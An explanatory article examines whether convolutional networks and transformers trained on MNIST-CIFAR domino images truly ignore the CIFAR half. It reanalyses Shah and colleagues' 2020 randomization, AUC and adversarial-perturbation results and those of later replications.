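# MNIST-CIFAR domino images: do networks that read the digit ignore the CIFAR half completely?

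## The images and the question they pose

A domino image is a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, like the two ends of a domino tile. Machine-learning researchers build such images to find out which part of a picture a neural network uses when either part would be enough. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step until the function's output agrees with the labels on a set of examples. In the basic dataset, each digit always appears with the same kind of photograph, so a network could learn the label from the digit, the photograph or both. In 2020 a group of researchers reported that convolutional networks, a standard kind for images, learned the digit and ignored the photograph completely. Whether they ignored it completely depends on what one measures and what one means by "ignore".

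### Building a domino image

The digits come from MNIST, which contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits handwritten by Census Bureau employees and high-school students (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each image is 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, and the digit fits inside a 20 by 20 box.

The photographs come from CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The two classes that matter here are "automobile", which covers sedans, SUVs and similar vehicles, and "truck", which covers only big trucks. Neither class includes pickups.

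To join the two, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, surround the digit with zeros until it measures 32 by 32. Zero is MNIST's background value, so the border only adds blank paper. They copy the grey digit into three identical channels, because a colour photograph has three (red, green and blue), and set it on top of the photograph. The result is a block of 3 × 64 × 32 numbers, 6,144 in all, half of them from each picture. A digit 0 on an automobile makes one class, and a digit 1 on a truck makes the other. (Shah and colleagues also tried other pairs of digits and photograph classes.)

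Shah and colleagues give 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, which are the sizes of the whole of CIFAR-10, but automobiles and trucks together supply only 10,000 and 2,000. Either each photograph appears about five times with different digits, or the figures describe the parent dataset. The main finding probably doesn't depend on this, but anyone who rebuilds the images has to choose whether to reuse photographs, and the number of distinct photographs limits what any network can learn about cars and trucks.

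Shah and colleagues called their dataset MNIST-CIFAR. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) uses the name "Dominoes", as does *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which applies it to a family of datasets with the digits 0 and 1 on top and harder images below (photographs, pictures of clothing, or the digits 7 and 9). The construction varies between papers. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) uses ten classes and always places digit *i* above a photograph from class *i*. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on classifiers robust to misleading cues, places the digit below the photograph, and the two usually but not always match: of 3,990 training cars, 3,592 come with a 0 and 398 with a 1. Results from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even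 when the images look alike.

*Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) calls the original version "the standard test used to assess simplicity bias", the tendency of training to find simple solutions. Many researchers had thought of this bias as a virtue, since it would help explain why large networks do well on new data instead of merely memorizing their training data.

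### The reported result, and why it surprised people

Shah and colleagues trained four well-known convolutional networks on domino images, and all four reached 100% test accuracy. When the researchers replaced the digit half with the digit from a randomly drawn image, accuracy fell to chance. When they randomized the CIFAR half instead, the networks' answers did not change, and the spread of their raw scores stayed essentially the same.

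A network outputs a raw score, called the logit, and a threshold turns it into a class. Here, say, a positive logit means "truck" and a negative one "automobile". Logits of 6 and 0.1 give the same answer, but a logit of 6 indicates much more confidence.

Shah and colleagues called the finding extreme simplicity bias. The photographs contained information that at least one of the four networks could learn to use. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when the researchers trained it to tell the automobiles from the trucks without any digits.

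The other reason for surprise is geometrical. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions separated by a decision boundary. The margin is the distance from an example to that boundary, and a large margin is desirable because a small disturbance then cannot push the example across. A classifier can achieve a larger margin by using more evidence. Suppose an example consists of two numbers, both +1 for one class and both −1 for the other. A boundary that uses only the first number is at distance 1 from every example. A boundary that uses the sum of the two is at distance √2, and with *d* such numbers the distance grows to √*d*.

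The squared pixel distance between two domino images is the squared distance between their digits plus the squared distance between their photographs, so any automobile image is farther from any truck image than their digits alone would make it. A boundary that used both halves would therefore have a wider margin than one that used only the digits.

The expectation also had some theoretical support. Earlier work, which Shah and colleagues cite, had proved that training drives linear networks towards the boundary with the largest margin, provided that a single flat boundary can separate the classes. Nobody had proved this for a deep convolutional network, so the domino result didn't contradict the theorem, but it did make it less plausible that the theorem describes large networks in practice.

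### Four combinations of digit and photograph

Two digits and two kinds of photograph give four combinations. The original setup trains only on two of them, the matching images, whose halves point to the same label. The other two are conflicting images, which appear only at test time. Scoring a conflicting image requires a convention about which answer is correct, and most researchers use the photograph's label. The last column gives the answers of a network that relies completely on the digit, meaning that its output depends only on the digit half.

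| Digit half | CIFAR half | Kind | Correct label | Answer under complete reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | automobile | matching | automobile | automobile (right) |
| 1 | truck | matching | truck | truck (right) |
| 0 | truck | conflicting | truck | automobile (wrong) |
| 1 | automobile | conflicting | automobile | truck (wrong) |

All ordinary test images are matching, so this network scores 100%. Randomizing the digit gives each photograph a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. This spreads the images evenly over the four rows, so the network scores 50%. On conflicting images alone, it scores 0%.

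These three measurements describe one behaviour, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. If a network gets a share *a* of matching images right and a share *c* of conflicting ones, its accuracy with a randomized digit is (*a* + *c*)/2. When *a* is 100%, a randomized accuracy of 50% means that *c* is 0%, so a network with 0% on conflicting images is no worse than one with 50% on randomized images.

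Researchers also report this behaviour in other ways. Kirichenko and colleagues treat the four rows as groups and report the accuracy on the worst one, which is 0% if the network relies completely on the digit. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, swaps the classes of one half but keeps the label. If the network relies completely on the digit, swapping the digits should flip every prediction and swapping the photographs should change none.

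All of these figures count right and wrong answers, so they can miss an influence that changes a network's score without changing its answer. For example, a network's logit could be 5d + c, where d depends on the digit and c on the photograph, and each is +1 for "truck" and −1 for "automobile". Matching images then get logits of 6 or −6, and conflicting ones get 4 or −4. The digit always determines the answer, so the accuracies are again 100%, 50% and 0%, exactly as under complete reliance on the digit, even though the photograph changes every logit.

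The AUC (area under the curve) can expose such a network because it measures how well the logits rank positive examples, here the trucks, above negative ones, regardless of the threshold. In its most common form it is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. If the digit is randomized for the imaginary network, the truck photographs score 6 or −4 and the automobile photographs score 4 or −6. A truck outranks an automobile in three of the four possible pairings, which gives an AUC of 0.75, whereas complete reliance on the digit would give 0.5. Randomizing the photograph instead doesn't reveal its influence, since every image with a 1 still outranks every image with a 0 and the AUC stays at 1. Shah and colleagues use a different curve, which plots precision against recall, but with equal numbers of trucks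 and automobiles chance is again 0.5, and the photograph's small effect would again raise the AUC above chance.

### In what sense the digit is simpler

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. If one class has only positive values of the feature and the other only negative values, one piece is enough. If one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides of it, the boundary needs two pieces, and five alternating bands need four. They built synthetic data in which they knew each feature's number of pieces in advance.

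Images come with no such count. Shah and colleagues write that the MNIST and CIFAR blocks "correspond to" the one-cut and many-band features of the synthetic data, and this is an analogy. For the digit it is a good one: a 1 usually has ink in the middle and a 0 usually doesn't, and Kirichenko and colleagues describe the choice between 0 and 1 as linearly separable, which means one piece. For the photographs, nobody has counted the pieces. It is not obvious how one would, because the definition refers to the best possible accuracy, and nobody knows what that is for telling small pictures of cars from small pictures of trucks. (The 95.4% is what one network managed.)

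The definition also treats each half as a single feature, but a photograph contains several: overall brightness, a dominant colour, edges at various heights, and a recognizable vehicle. Some of these may be about as simple as a digit but predict the label much less well. A network might use one of them slightly without representing anything like a truck.

The digit is still the easier half by almost any sensible measure, but for these reasons the experiments on images cannot show that networks prefer it *because* its boundary has fewer pieces. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) defines complexity differently, as the length of a rule's description, and weighs it against the length of the description the labels still need once the rule is known. On that account, a complex feature is worth using only if it shortens the description of the labels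 by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. The photograph cannot shorten the description of the labels when the digit already predicts every one.

### Four senses of "unused"

Shah and colleagues write that networks "remain invariant" to the complex feature and "ignore" it. Yunis, summarizing their finding, writes that no model "paid attention" to the CIFAR half. These phrases could mean at least four different things.

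*No effect on the answer* means that changing the photograph never changes the predicted class, and accuracy is the natural measure of this. The imaginary network with the five-to-one vote meets this definition, although the photograph contributes to all of its scores.

*No effect on the score* means that changing the photograph never changes the logit. This is complete reliance on the digit, which Shah and colleagues claim when they call networks "completely invariant". It implies no effect on the answer, but the answer can stay the same even when the logit changes. The claim is very strong, since one photograph that shifts one logit slightly would refute it, whether or not the shift matters.

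*Absent from the hidden layers* concerns what happens between the pixels and the logit. Each hidden layer of a network turns the image into a new list of numbers. If those numbers differ systematically between cars and trucks, a second, simple classifier can learn to recover the CIFAR class from them. The class can be present in the hidden layers and still have no effect on the logit, because the last layer may give the relevant numbers no weight. Kirichenko and colleagues base their paper on this distinction between what a network relies on and what it represents. Yunis also notes that his swapping test measures only final predictions, so it could miss information about the photograph in the middle layers. In principle, the reverse can happen too. The hidden layers might lose the difference between cars and trucks but keep the photograph's brightness, which might slightly change the logit.

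*Never learned* is a claim about the whole of training, whereas the other three describe a network at one moment, usually the end. It is the hardest to establish. A network's random initial weights already pass some information about the photograph from layer to layer, so a classifier that recovers the CIFAR class from a trained network does not show that training put the information there. Failure to recover the class at the end is just as ambiguous. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* proposes that a network which can fit its training data with simple features effectively "forgets" the others, including the random ones it started with. At the end of training, such a network would look just like one in which the photograph had never registered. Telling the two apart requires examining the network before training and at points along the way.

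## What happens when one half is randomized

Researchers can test whether a network uses one half of a domino image by randomizing that half, so that it no longer predicts the label, and checking whether the network's output changes. Shah and colleagues base their claim that networks rely completely on the MNIST half on this test, and later papers have also used it.

### The procedure and its two criteria

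The test uses a network already trained on matching images, with no further training. For each test image, the researcher replaces the digit with one from another test image chosen at random, keeping the original photograph and label. The researcher then records the network's accuracy, AUC and logit distribution on the altered images, and repeats the test replacing the photographs instead of the digits.

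Shah and colleagues define the procedure for any set *S* of input numbers and write *S*ᶜ for the rest. For domino images, *S* is the 3,072 numbers of the digit half and *S*ᶜ is the 3,072 numbers of the CIFAR half. The *S*-randomized accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly, according to their original labels, after *S* is replaced.

Replacing the photograph with a randomly drawn one has an advantage over blacking it out. The network never saw a black rectangle there in training, so a change in its output might only reflect the unfamiliar input. A randomly drawn photograph is the kind of image it did see, though the combination with the digit can still be new, since the two halves conflict in about half of the altered images.

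The paper's criteria for complete reliance on the digit combine the two passes:

| Randomized half | Accuracy | AUC | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0.50 | 0.50 | randomly shuffled between the classes |
| CIFAR | same as on ordinary images | same as on ordinary images | essentially identical distribution |

From the first row, Shah and colleagues conclude that the network "depends exclusively" on the digit, and from the second that it is "invariant" to the photograph. "Shuffled" means that a truck photograph under a 0 now gets the kind of logit that automobile images used to get, so the trucks' logits become a mix of the two classes' original logits.

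A network that relies only on the digit must produce this pattern, apart from small fluctuations from the random draw. But some networks that do use the photograph also produce this pattern, or one so close to it that the test cannot tell the two kinds of network apart.

### Results for four convolutional networks

Shah and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which have between 2 million and 24 million weights in the released code. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of images. The step size started at 0.05 and fell to a fifth of its previous value every 30 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They did not use data augmentation, meaning altered copies of the images such as mirrored photographs. Training stopped after 500 epochs, or earlier if the training loss, the error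 that training reduces, fell below 0.01.

They ran the test on three versions of the dataset with different classes. On all three, all four networks had an AUC of 1.00 on ordinary images and again 1.00 with the photograph randomized. With the digit randomized, the AUCs were as follows:

| Network | A: 0 + automobile, 1 + truck | B: 1 + automobile, 4 + truck | C: 0 + airplane, 1 + ship |
|---|---|---|---|
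| MobileNetV2 | 0.53 ± 0.01 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.01 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.53 ± 0.01 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.01 |

The logits show the same pattern. According to the main text, randomizing the digit shuffled the logits of the true positives, while randomizing the photograph left their distribution essentially unchanged. The figure caption swaps the two conditions, but this is almost certainly a mistake because the AUCs agree with the main text.

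A similar mistake affects the accuracies. A table about adversarial training (training on deliberately disturbed images) also includes results for three of the networks after ordinary training. With one half randomized, their accuracies were 49.3% for MobileNetV2, 49.4% for DenseNet121 and 50.1% for ResNet50. The column is labeled as randomizing the CIFAR half, but these must be the accuracies with the digit randomized. Otherwise, the networks would have needed the photograph to do better than chance, which contradicts both the AUCs of 1.00 and the conclusion Shah and colleagues draw from the same table.

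The released code also helps explain the stated 50,000 training images. The function that builds the domino images joins the first digit to the first photograph, the second to the second, and so on until either runs out, so it uses no photograph twice. For automobiles and trucks this gives 5,000 training images per class, 10,000 in all, and a little under 2,000 test images, because MNIST has only 980 zeros in its test set. The figures of 50,000 and 10,000 therefore probably describe CIFAR-10 as a whole. The smaller test set matters below because it affects how much an AUC can vary by chance.

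### Could the networks have learned the photographs?

In the control experiment, GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the photographs alone, so it had enough data and a suitable architecture to learn them. If it ignores the photographs in the domino images, the reason is not that it cannot learn them.

The control is weaker than its counterpart on the synthetic data. There, Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and found that networks reached 100% on the complex features with the same number of examples, so the simple and complex features were equally good evidence. On domino images, the digit is slightly better evidence than the photograph. It would still make sense for a network that had learned both well to follow the digit whenever they conflicted, which complicates the test.

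### Why chance accuracy is weak evidence

An ideal observer who knows exactly how reliable each half is would combine them, if they are independent evidence, by adding their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If, for illustration, the digit alone gives the right answer 99.9% of the time and the photograph alone 95.4%, their log-odds are about 6.9 and 3.0. The observer then favours the shared answer by 9.9 when the halves agree, and the digit's answer by 3.9 when they conflict.

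The observer therefore always gives the digit's answer, except perhaps in rare cases such as a smudged digit paired with a very clear truck. With randomized digits, its accuracy is about 50%, the same as that of a network that cannot see the photograph, even though the observer uses the photograph as well as possible. So chance accuracy on randomized digits is compatible with anything from no use of the photograph to perfect use of it, as long as the digit is the more reliable half. It does show that the photograph almost never changes the answer.

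The AUC is the stricter test. With the digit randomized, the ideal observer's AUC is about 0.73, well above any value in the table. Shah and colleagues make the general point that an ideal classifier relying on both halves would have an AUC clearly above chance even with a random digit.

The imaginary network that weights the digit five times as heavily as the photograph has an AUC of 0.75 with random digits. The AUC would still be 0.75 if the photograph's weight were 0.001 instead of 1, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But the example gives every 1 exactly the same score. Without that simplification, an AUC well below 0.75 wouldn't show that the photograph contributes nothing.

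### How much room an AUC of 0.53 leaves

A thick upright 1 may produce a higher logit than a thin slanted one, and this variation can hide a small contribution from the photograph. To model it, let the score be *a* × digit + *b* × photograph + noise, where the noise represents differences between digits of the same class and is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

Now compare a random truck photograph with a random automobile photograph after randomizing the digits. Half the time they carry different digits, the digits settle the order, and the truck comes out ahead in half of these cases. That contributes ¼ to the AUC. In the other half the digits are the same, and the order depends on the photographs and the noise. The truck's score is then higher by 2*b* on average, and the difference of two noisy scores has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The truck wins with probability Φ(√2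 *b*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Altogether, as long as *a* is much larger than *b* and σ,

AUC = ¼ + ½ Φ(√2 *b*/σ).

For a digit weight of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, this gives:

| Weight of the photograph (*b*) | Accuracy, digit randomized | AUC, digit randomized | AUC, photograph randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
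| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.53 corresponds to a photograph weight of about 0.21, which is roughly a tenth of the standard deviation and, in this example, about 2% of the digit's weight. The last column does not change, as with the five-to-one network.

The AUCs are strong evidence that the networks make no substantial use of the difference between cars and trucks, but they cannot rule out slight use. The 2% depends on the assumed spread of the digit logits, and if they varied more, the same AUC would be consistent with a larger contribution.

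The twelve AUCs hint that the photograph has a slight effect on the score. None is below 0.50, and their average is a little under 0.52. If all the networks relied completely on the digit, we would expect about as many values below 0.50 as above it. On the synthetic data, where Shah and colleagues tested fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks in the same way, the values did fall between 0.49 and 0.51.

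It's only a hint, though. With about 1,000 test photographs per class, the random pairing of photographs with digits typically shifts the AUC of a network that reads only the digit by about 0.01. The one value of 0.53 differs from 0.5 by two or three times that amount. Four networks tested on the same pairing would also shift in the same direction, so the twelve values may amount to far fewer independent observations.

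The test would be more sensitive if it ranked trucks against automobiles only among images with the same digit, instead of ranking all trucks against all automobiles. The digit then could not affect the ranking, and an overall AUC of 0.53 in the model above would become 0.56.

It is also unclear which AUC these numbers are. The calculations above use the common ROC AUC, which measures ranking, whereas Shah and colleagues define theirs by the precision–recall curve. Recall is the share of all trucks that score above a threshold, and precision is the share of trucks among all images above it. In the noise-free five-to-one example, the top-scoring images are half the trucks, at a precision of 1. Lowering the threshold adds half the automobiles, which reduces precision to ½, and then the remaining trucks, which raises it to ⅔. The area under this curve is between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on how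 the points are joined, compared with a ROC AUC of 0.75.

The helper functions in the released code, however, compute the area under the ROC curve. The difference hardly matters near chance. In the model with noise, a precision–recall area of 0.53 also corresponds to a photograph weight of about a tenth of the standard deviation.

### Comparing distributions and comparing images

Shah and colleagues compare the distributions of logits before and after the photograph changes and find them "essentially identical". This doesn't show that the photograph has no effect on the score, because two groups of images can have the same distribution of logits even if every individual logit has changed.

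For example, suppose a bright photograph raises the logit by 1 and a dark one lowers it by 1, and that automobiles and trucks are equally often bright. Exchanging the photographs at random changes the logit of about half the images by 2. The distribution of logits stays the same, because as many photographs are bright as before. The AUC with the digit randomized also stays at 0.5, since brightness is unrelated to the label. This network would pass every criterion in the paper without being invariant to the photograph.

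A contribution that does depend on the class can also go unnoticed. In the model with a digit weight of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and a photograph weight of 0.2, randomizing the photographs lowers the average logit of the truck images from 10.2 to 10. This shift is a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to see in overlaid histograms.

A paired comparison would avoid both problems. The researcher records the logit for one image, replaces the photograph, and measures the change in the logit. The digit stays the same, so variation due to the digit cancels. In the brightness example the differences would be 2, 0 or −2. In the other example, replacing a truck with an automobile would lower the logit by exactly 0.4 under the simple additive model. A network that ignores the photograph completely would give a difference of zero every time, apart from rounding error.

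Complete reliance on one half is a claim about individual images, so testing it requires comparing the network's outputs on each original image and its altered version. The function in the released code that builds randomized images isn't suited to this because it shuffles the test set without tracking which altered image came from which original. The shuffled set is still enough for comparing accuracies and distributions.

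### When training stopped, and what the experiments varied

Training probably ends well before the limit of 500 epochs, because it also stops when the training loss reaches 0.01. This loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over the images. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a typical probability of about 99%. Telling a 0 from a 1 is so easy that a network can probably reach this level within a few epochs using the digit alone.

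By the time the network has learned the digit, the photograph has had little time to influence it. Each image's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network gives the wrong label, so the effect is fifty times weaker when the network is 99% sure of the right label than when it is undecided. The network could keep learning slowly from the photographs after it masters the digit, and a rule that stops training at that point would miss this. The experiment therefore shows how networks behave soon after they learn the digit, but not whether much longer training would change this behavior.

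The range of conditions is also narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Shah and colleagues state that they confirmed extreme simplicity bias across optimizers, activation functions and methods of regularization, which are ways of discouraging overly complicated solutions. They ran those checks on the synthetic data, with small fully connected networks:

- three optimizers (SGD, Adam and RMSProp), each with four activation functions
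- dropout, which switches off random units during training, at rates up to 10%, with different penalties on large weights
- two schemes for random initial weights, scaled from a tenth to ten times their usual size
- ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks

The randomized AUCs for the first three stayed close to 0.5, and the ensembles still relied only on the simple feature when there was one. For domino images, the paper covers only four architectures, three class pairs, one training recipe and the adversarial variant. Yunis therefore slightly overstates the result in writing that Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored the photographs on this dataset even with regularization and ensembling.

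Simplicity bias was less extreme in one synthetic check, in which Shah and colleagues started a network from weights that already relied on complex features, then trained it on data that also contained a simple one. When the pre-trained weights made up at least half of the starting weights, the network came to rely less on the complex features but didn't abandon them completely. Extreme simplicity bias may therefore depend on starting from random weights. All four convolutional networks learned the domino images from scratch, so a network pre-trained on photographs might behave differently.

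### The test on other kinds of network

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, ran the randomization test on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. A transformer cuts the image into patches, and every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network starts by combining neighbouring pixels. This could conceivably make it easier for a transformer to use both halves.

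The researchers were studying a training penalty that favours simple functions. It gradually blends one training image into another, records how the network's output changes, fits a polynomial to these outputs and penalizes the high-degree terms. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the accuracy of ViT-Tiny from 87.8% to 90.8%. They chose domino images as a case where the penalty should fail, because the simpler feature is not the one a user would want the network to learn.

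| Test images | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.85% | 99.90% |
| Digit randomized | 48.05% | 47.95% |
| Photograph randomized | 99.85% | 99.90% |

The transformer behaves like the convolutional networks, with or without the penalty. All six figures are multiples of 0.05 percentage points, as expected if the test set contains 2,000 photographs of automobiles and trucks. On that assumption, the first network made three errors on ordinary images and three with the photographs randomized. With the digits randomized, the two networks differed by only two correct answers, which is easy to explain if both saw the same random draw and followed the digit nearly every time. That would also explain why both scored 48% instead of 50%, since a draw of 2,000 images can easily be off by a percentage point or two.

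Zhang and colleagues report only accuracies for this experiment, so it does not test whether the photograph affects the score. It is a good replication, in a quite different architecture, of the finding that the photograph has no effect on the answer, but the photograph would not have changed the ideal observer's answer either.

Yunis trained a four-layer multilayer perceptron, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, for 2,000 epochs. In his swapping test, replacing the digits at the start gave nearly 100% error, while replacing the photographs did not change the predictions. The long training partly addresses the worry about early stopping, but his test, too, detects only changes in the network's predictions.

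Yunis then trained the network in successive rounds, each from new random weights. After each round, he computed the singular value decomposition of every layer's weight matrix. This decomposition ranks input directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and he stored the top three for each layer. In each later round, he removed the components along all the stored directions from the weights and from every update to them, so the network could no longer solve the task as it had in earlier rounds.

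As the rounds went on, the error from swapping photographs rose from near zero to more than 60%, and the error from swapping digits fell below 50%. Performance on ordinary images got worse, as expected for a network that has lost access to the easier half. The experiment is a positive control for the swap test, because it shows that the test detects use of the photographs once the network is forced to use them. It also extends the GoogLeNet control to a much simpler architecture, which can evidently get some useful information from the photographs.

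Yunis also tried two gentler changes on the domino images. One was Muon, a recent optimizer meant to make better use of the weaker directions in a weight matrix. The other removed a single direction from each update, treating all the weights as one long vector rather than as separate matrices. Neither led to significant use of the photographs. These results partly fill a gap left by the 2020 experiments, which compared optimizers only on synthetic data.

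The test has also become a benchmark for self-supervised learning, where an encoder network learns to turn images into useful features without labels, and a separate classifier then learns to predict the labels from those features. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* calls the condition with ordinary images rNONE, the one with randomized digits rMNIST, and the one with randomized photographs rCIFAR. It measures simplicity bias by the drop in performance from rNONE to rMNIST.

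Chance performance on rMNIST can come from the last-layer classifier alone. The same paper points out that the digit features are bound to be more predictive and to vary more than the photograph features, so the classifier will lean towards the digit even if the encoder has learned both. Randomizing the input of an ordinary network therefore can't show whether information about the photograph is lost in the last layer or before it.

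## What small changes to the digit show

Randomizing one half of a domino image can change thousands of pixel values. Shah and colleagues also looked for a very small change that makes a trained network give wrong answers, and checked which half of the image it fell on. They then trained networks to withstand such changes, to see whether this would make them rely more on the photograph.

### One perturbation for most images

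An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a network misclassify it. Attackers usually compute a new one for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, require that the pattern's size stay below a chosen limit and that adding it change the network's answer on at least a chosen share of images.

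Two common measures of the size of a change are the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. An ℓ2 limit applies to all pixels together, so changing the digit leaves less room to change the photograph, whereas an ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately.

The algorithm starts from a blank pattern and goes through a sample of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't already change the network's answer on an image, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would move the perturbed image across the decision boundary and adds it to the pattern. If the pattern is then too large, the algorithm cuts it back to the permitted size. It keeps going through the sample until the pattern changes the answer on enough of the images.

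Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Patterns that shifted no pixel value by more than 10 (on a scale of 0 to 255) changed the networks' answers on 78% to 94% of images that the algorithm had not used to make them.

The algorithm stops at the first pattern that works well enough, which may not be the smallest. When the researchers shuffled the sample and reran the algorithm, they got patterns that pointed in almost unrelated directions. A universal perturbation therefore exposes one weakness of a network, which may have many others.

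### Where it falls on a domino image

Shah and colleagues computed a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 limit for a DenseNet121 trained normally on domino images. The digit half received 99.3% of the perturbation budget, but only a few of its pixels changed. They describe the CIFAR half as unperturbed. On the synthetic data, more than 99% of the budget went to the simplest feature.

This is good evidence that the network's answer is easiest to change by altering the digit, and it agrees with the randomization test. It's much weaker evidence that the photograph has no influence, because an ℓ2 budget exaggerates differences in importance.

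The imaginary network with the logit 5*d* + *c* shows why. On a matching truck image, *d* and *c* are both 1, so the logit is 6. The shortest change that brings the logit to zero alters each input in proportion to its weight, taking about 1.15 off *d* and 0.23 off *c*. The digit accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the squared length of this change, although its weight is only five times the photograph's. The change has length 1.18, and changing *d* alone would require a length of 1.2, which is only slightly longer.

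In the same two-number model, a share of 99.3% means the digit's weight is about 12 times the photograph's if the share refers to squared length, and about 8 times if it refers to length. These ratios are not estimates for DenseNet121, because a real network has thousands of inputs and a curved boundary. Still, a share this high is compatible with some use of the photograph.

The remaining 0.7% is at most slight evidence against complete reliance on the digit. If the logit did not depend on the CIFAR half, the shortest perturbation would leave that half unchanged. But the search may not find the shortest perturbation, and a search that starts from random noise can leave some of that noise in the photograph, so the 0.7% may not reflect any dependence on the CIFAR half.

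### The margin argument

Shah and colleagues attribute the network's vulnerability to its small margin. A classifier that uses *d* independent, equally good features has a margin √*d* times as large as one that uses a single feature, and the smallest change that fools it must alter every feature instead of just one. With 50 features, the default in the synthetic data, the classifier that uses them all withstands changes about seven times as large as the single-feature classifier does.

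The argument is sound for data of that kind, but it's unclear what *d* should be for domino images. Counting the two halves gives 2, and a classifier that used both equally would then withstand changes only 41% larger. Counting pixels gives thousands, but a single pixel provides almost no information about whether a photograph shows a car or a truck. The argument suggests that using the photograph would help, but it doesn't determine how much.

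The location of the perturbation supports Shah and colleagues' interpretation more than its size does. Vulnerability to small changes doesn't show that a network relies on one simple feature, since the ImageNet networks were also vulnerable and their images contained no digits.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) gives some support for the broader link between simplicity and vulnerability. It tested two ResNets and a vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 photographs, against several kinds of attack. Robustness to most attacks tended to rise with the complexity of the network, as Shah and colleagues' account would predict. The paper notes that it could not reduce the simplicity bias of the ResNets, which rules out a fair comparison with the transformer on some of the attacks. Because the experiment used ordinary photographs, it doesn't show which half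 of a domino image a network uses.

### Training against perturbations

If ignoring the photograph leaves a network with a small margin, training it to withstand perturbations might make it use both halves. Shah and colleagues tested this with adversarial training, which alters the training images before each weight update, searching for the changes that most increase the network's error within a set limit. They let each pixel value change by at most 0.30 (an ℓ∞ budget) and searched for each image's change in 40 small steps.

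Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after such an attack. The last column uses the paper's own label.

| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | "CIFAR10-randomized" accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | standard | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.493 |
| MobileNetV2 | adversarial | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.493 |
| DenseNet121 | standard | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.494 |
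| DenseNet121 | adversarial | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.501 |
| ResNet50 | standard | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.501 |
| ResNet50 | adversarial | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.499 |

Adversarial training worked very well as a defence, but Shah and colleagues conclude from the last column that the networks still "exclusively rely on the MNIST block".

This is the mislabelled column mentioned earlier, and it almost certainly reports accuracy with the *digit* randomized. Taken literally, its label would imply the opposite conclusion.

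A later replication supports this reading. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, repeated the adversarial training with the same budget. With randomized digits, their accuracies were 49.2% for both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and 51.6% for VGG-16, another convolutional network. (They also list 10,000 training images and 1,960 test images for the dataset, as the released code implies.)

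With the label corrected, the table no longer has a column for randomized photographs. But accuracy is nearly 100% on matching images and about 50% with random digits, which together imply that it would be close to 100% with randomized photographs. So the conclusion that the photograph did not affect the *answer* still holds.

### Why a budget of 0.30 settles little

A network may ignore the photograph after this training because the perturbation budget of 0.30 is so large. For CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If the domino images use the same scale, 0.30 is nearly ten times as large.

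The pixels probably run from 0 to 1. Tao and colleagues took the dataset from Shah and colleagues' released code, and they describe a budget of 1 as covering the entire space of the digit half, which makes sense only on that scale. Even on a scale from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.30 would be almost five times the usual one.

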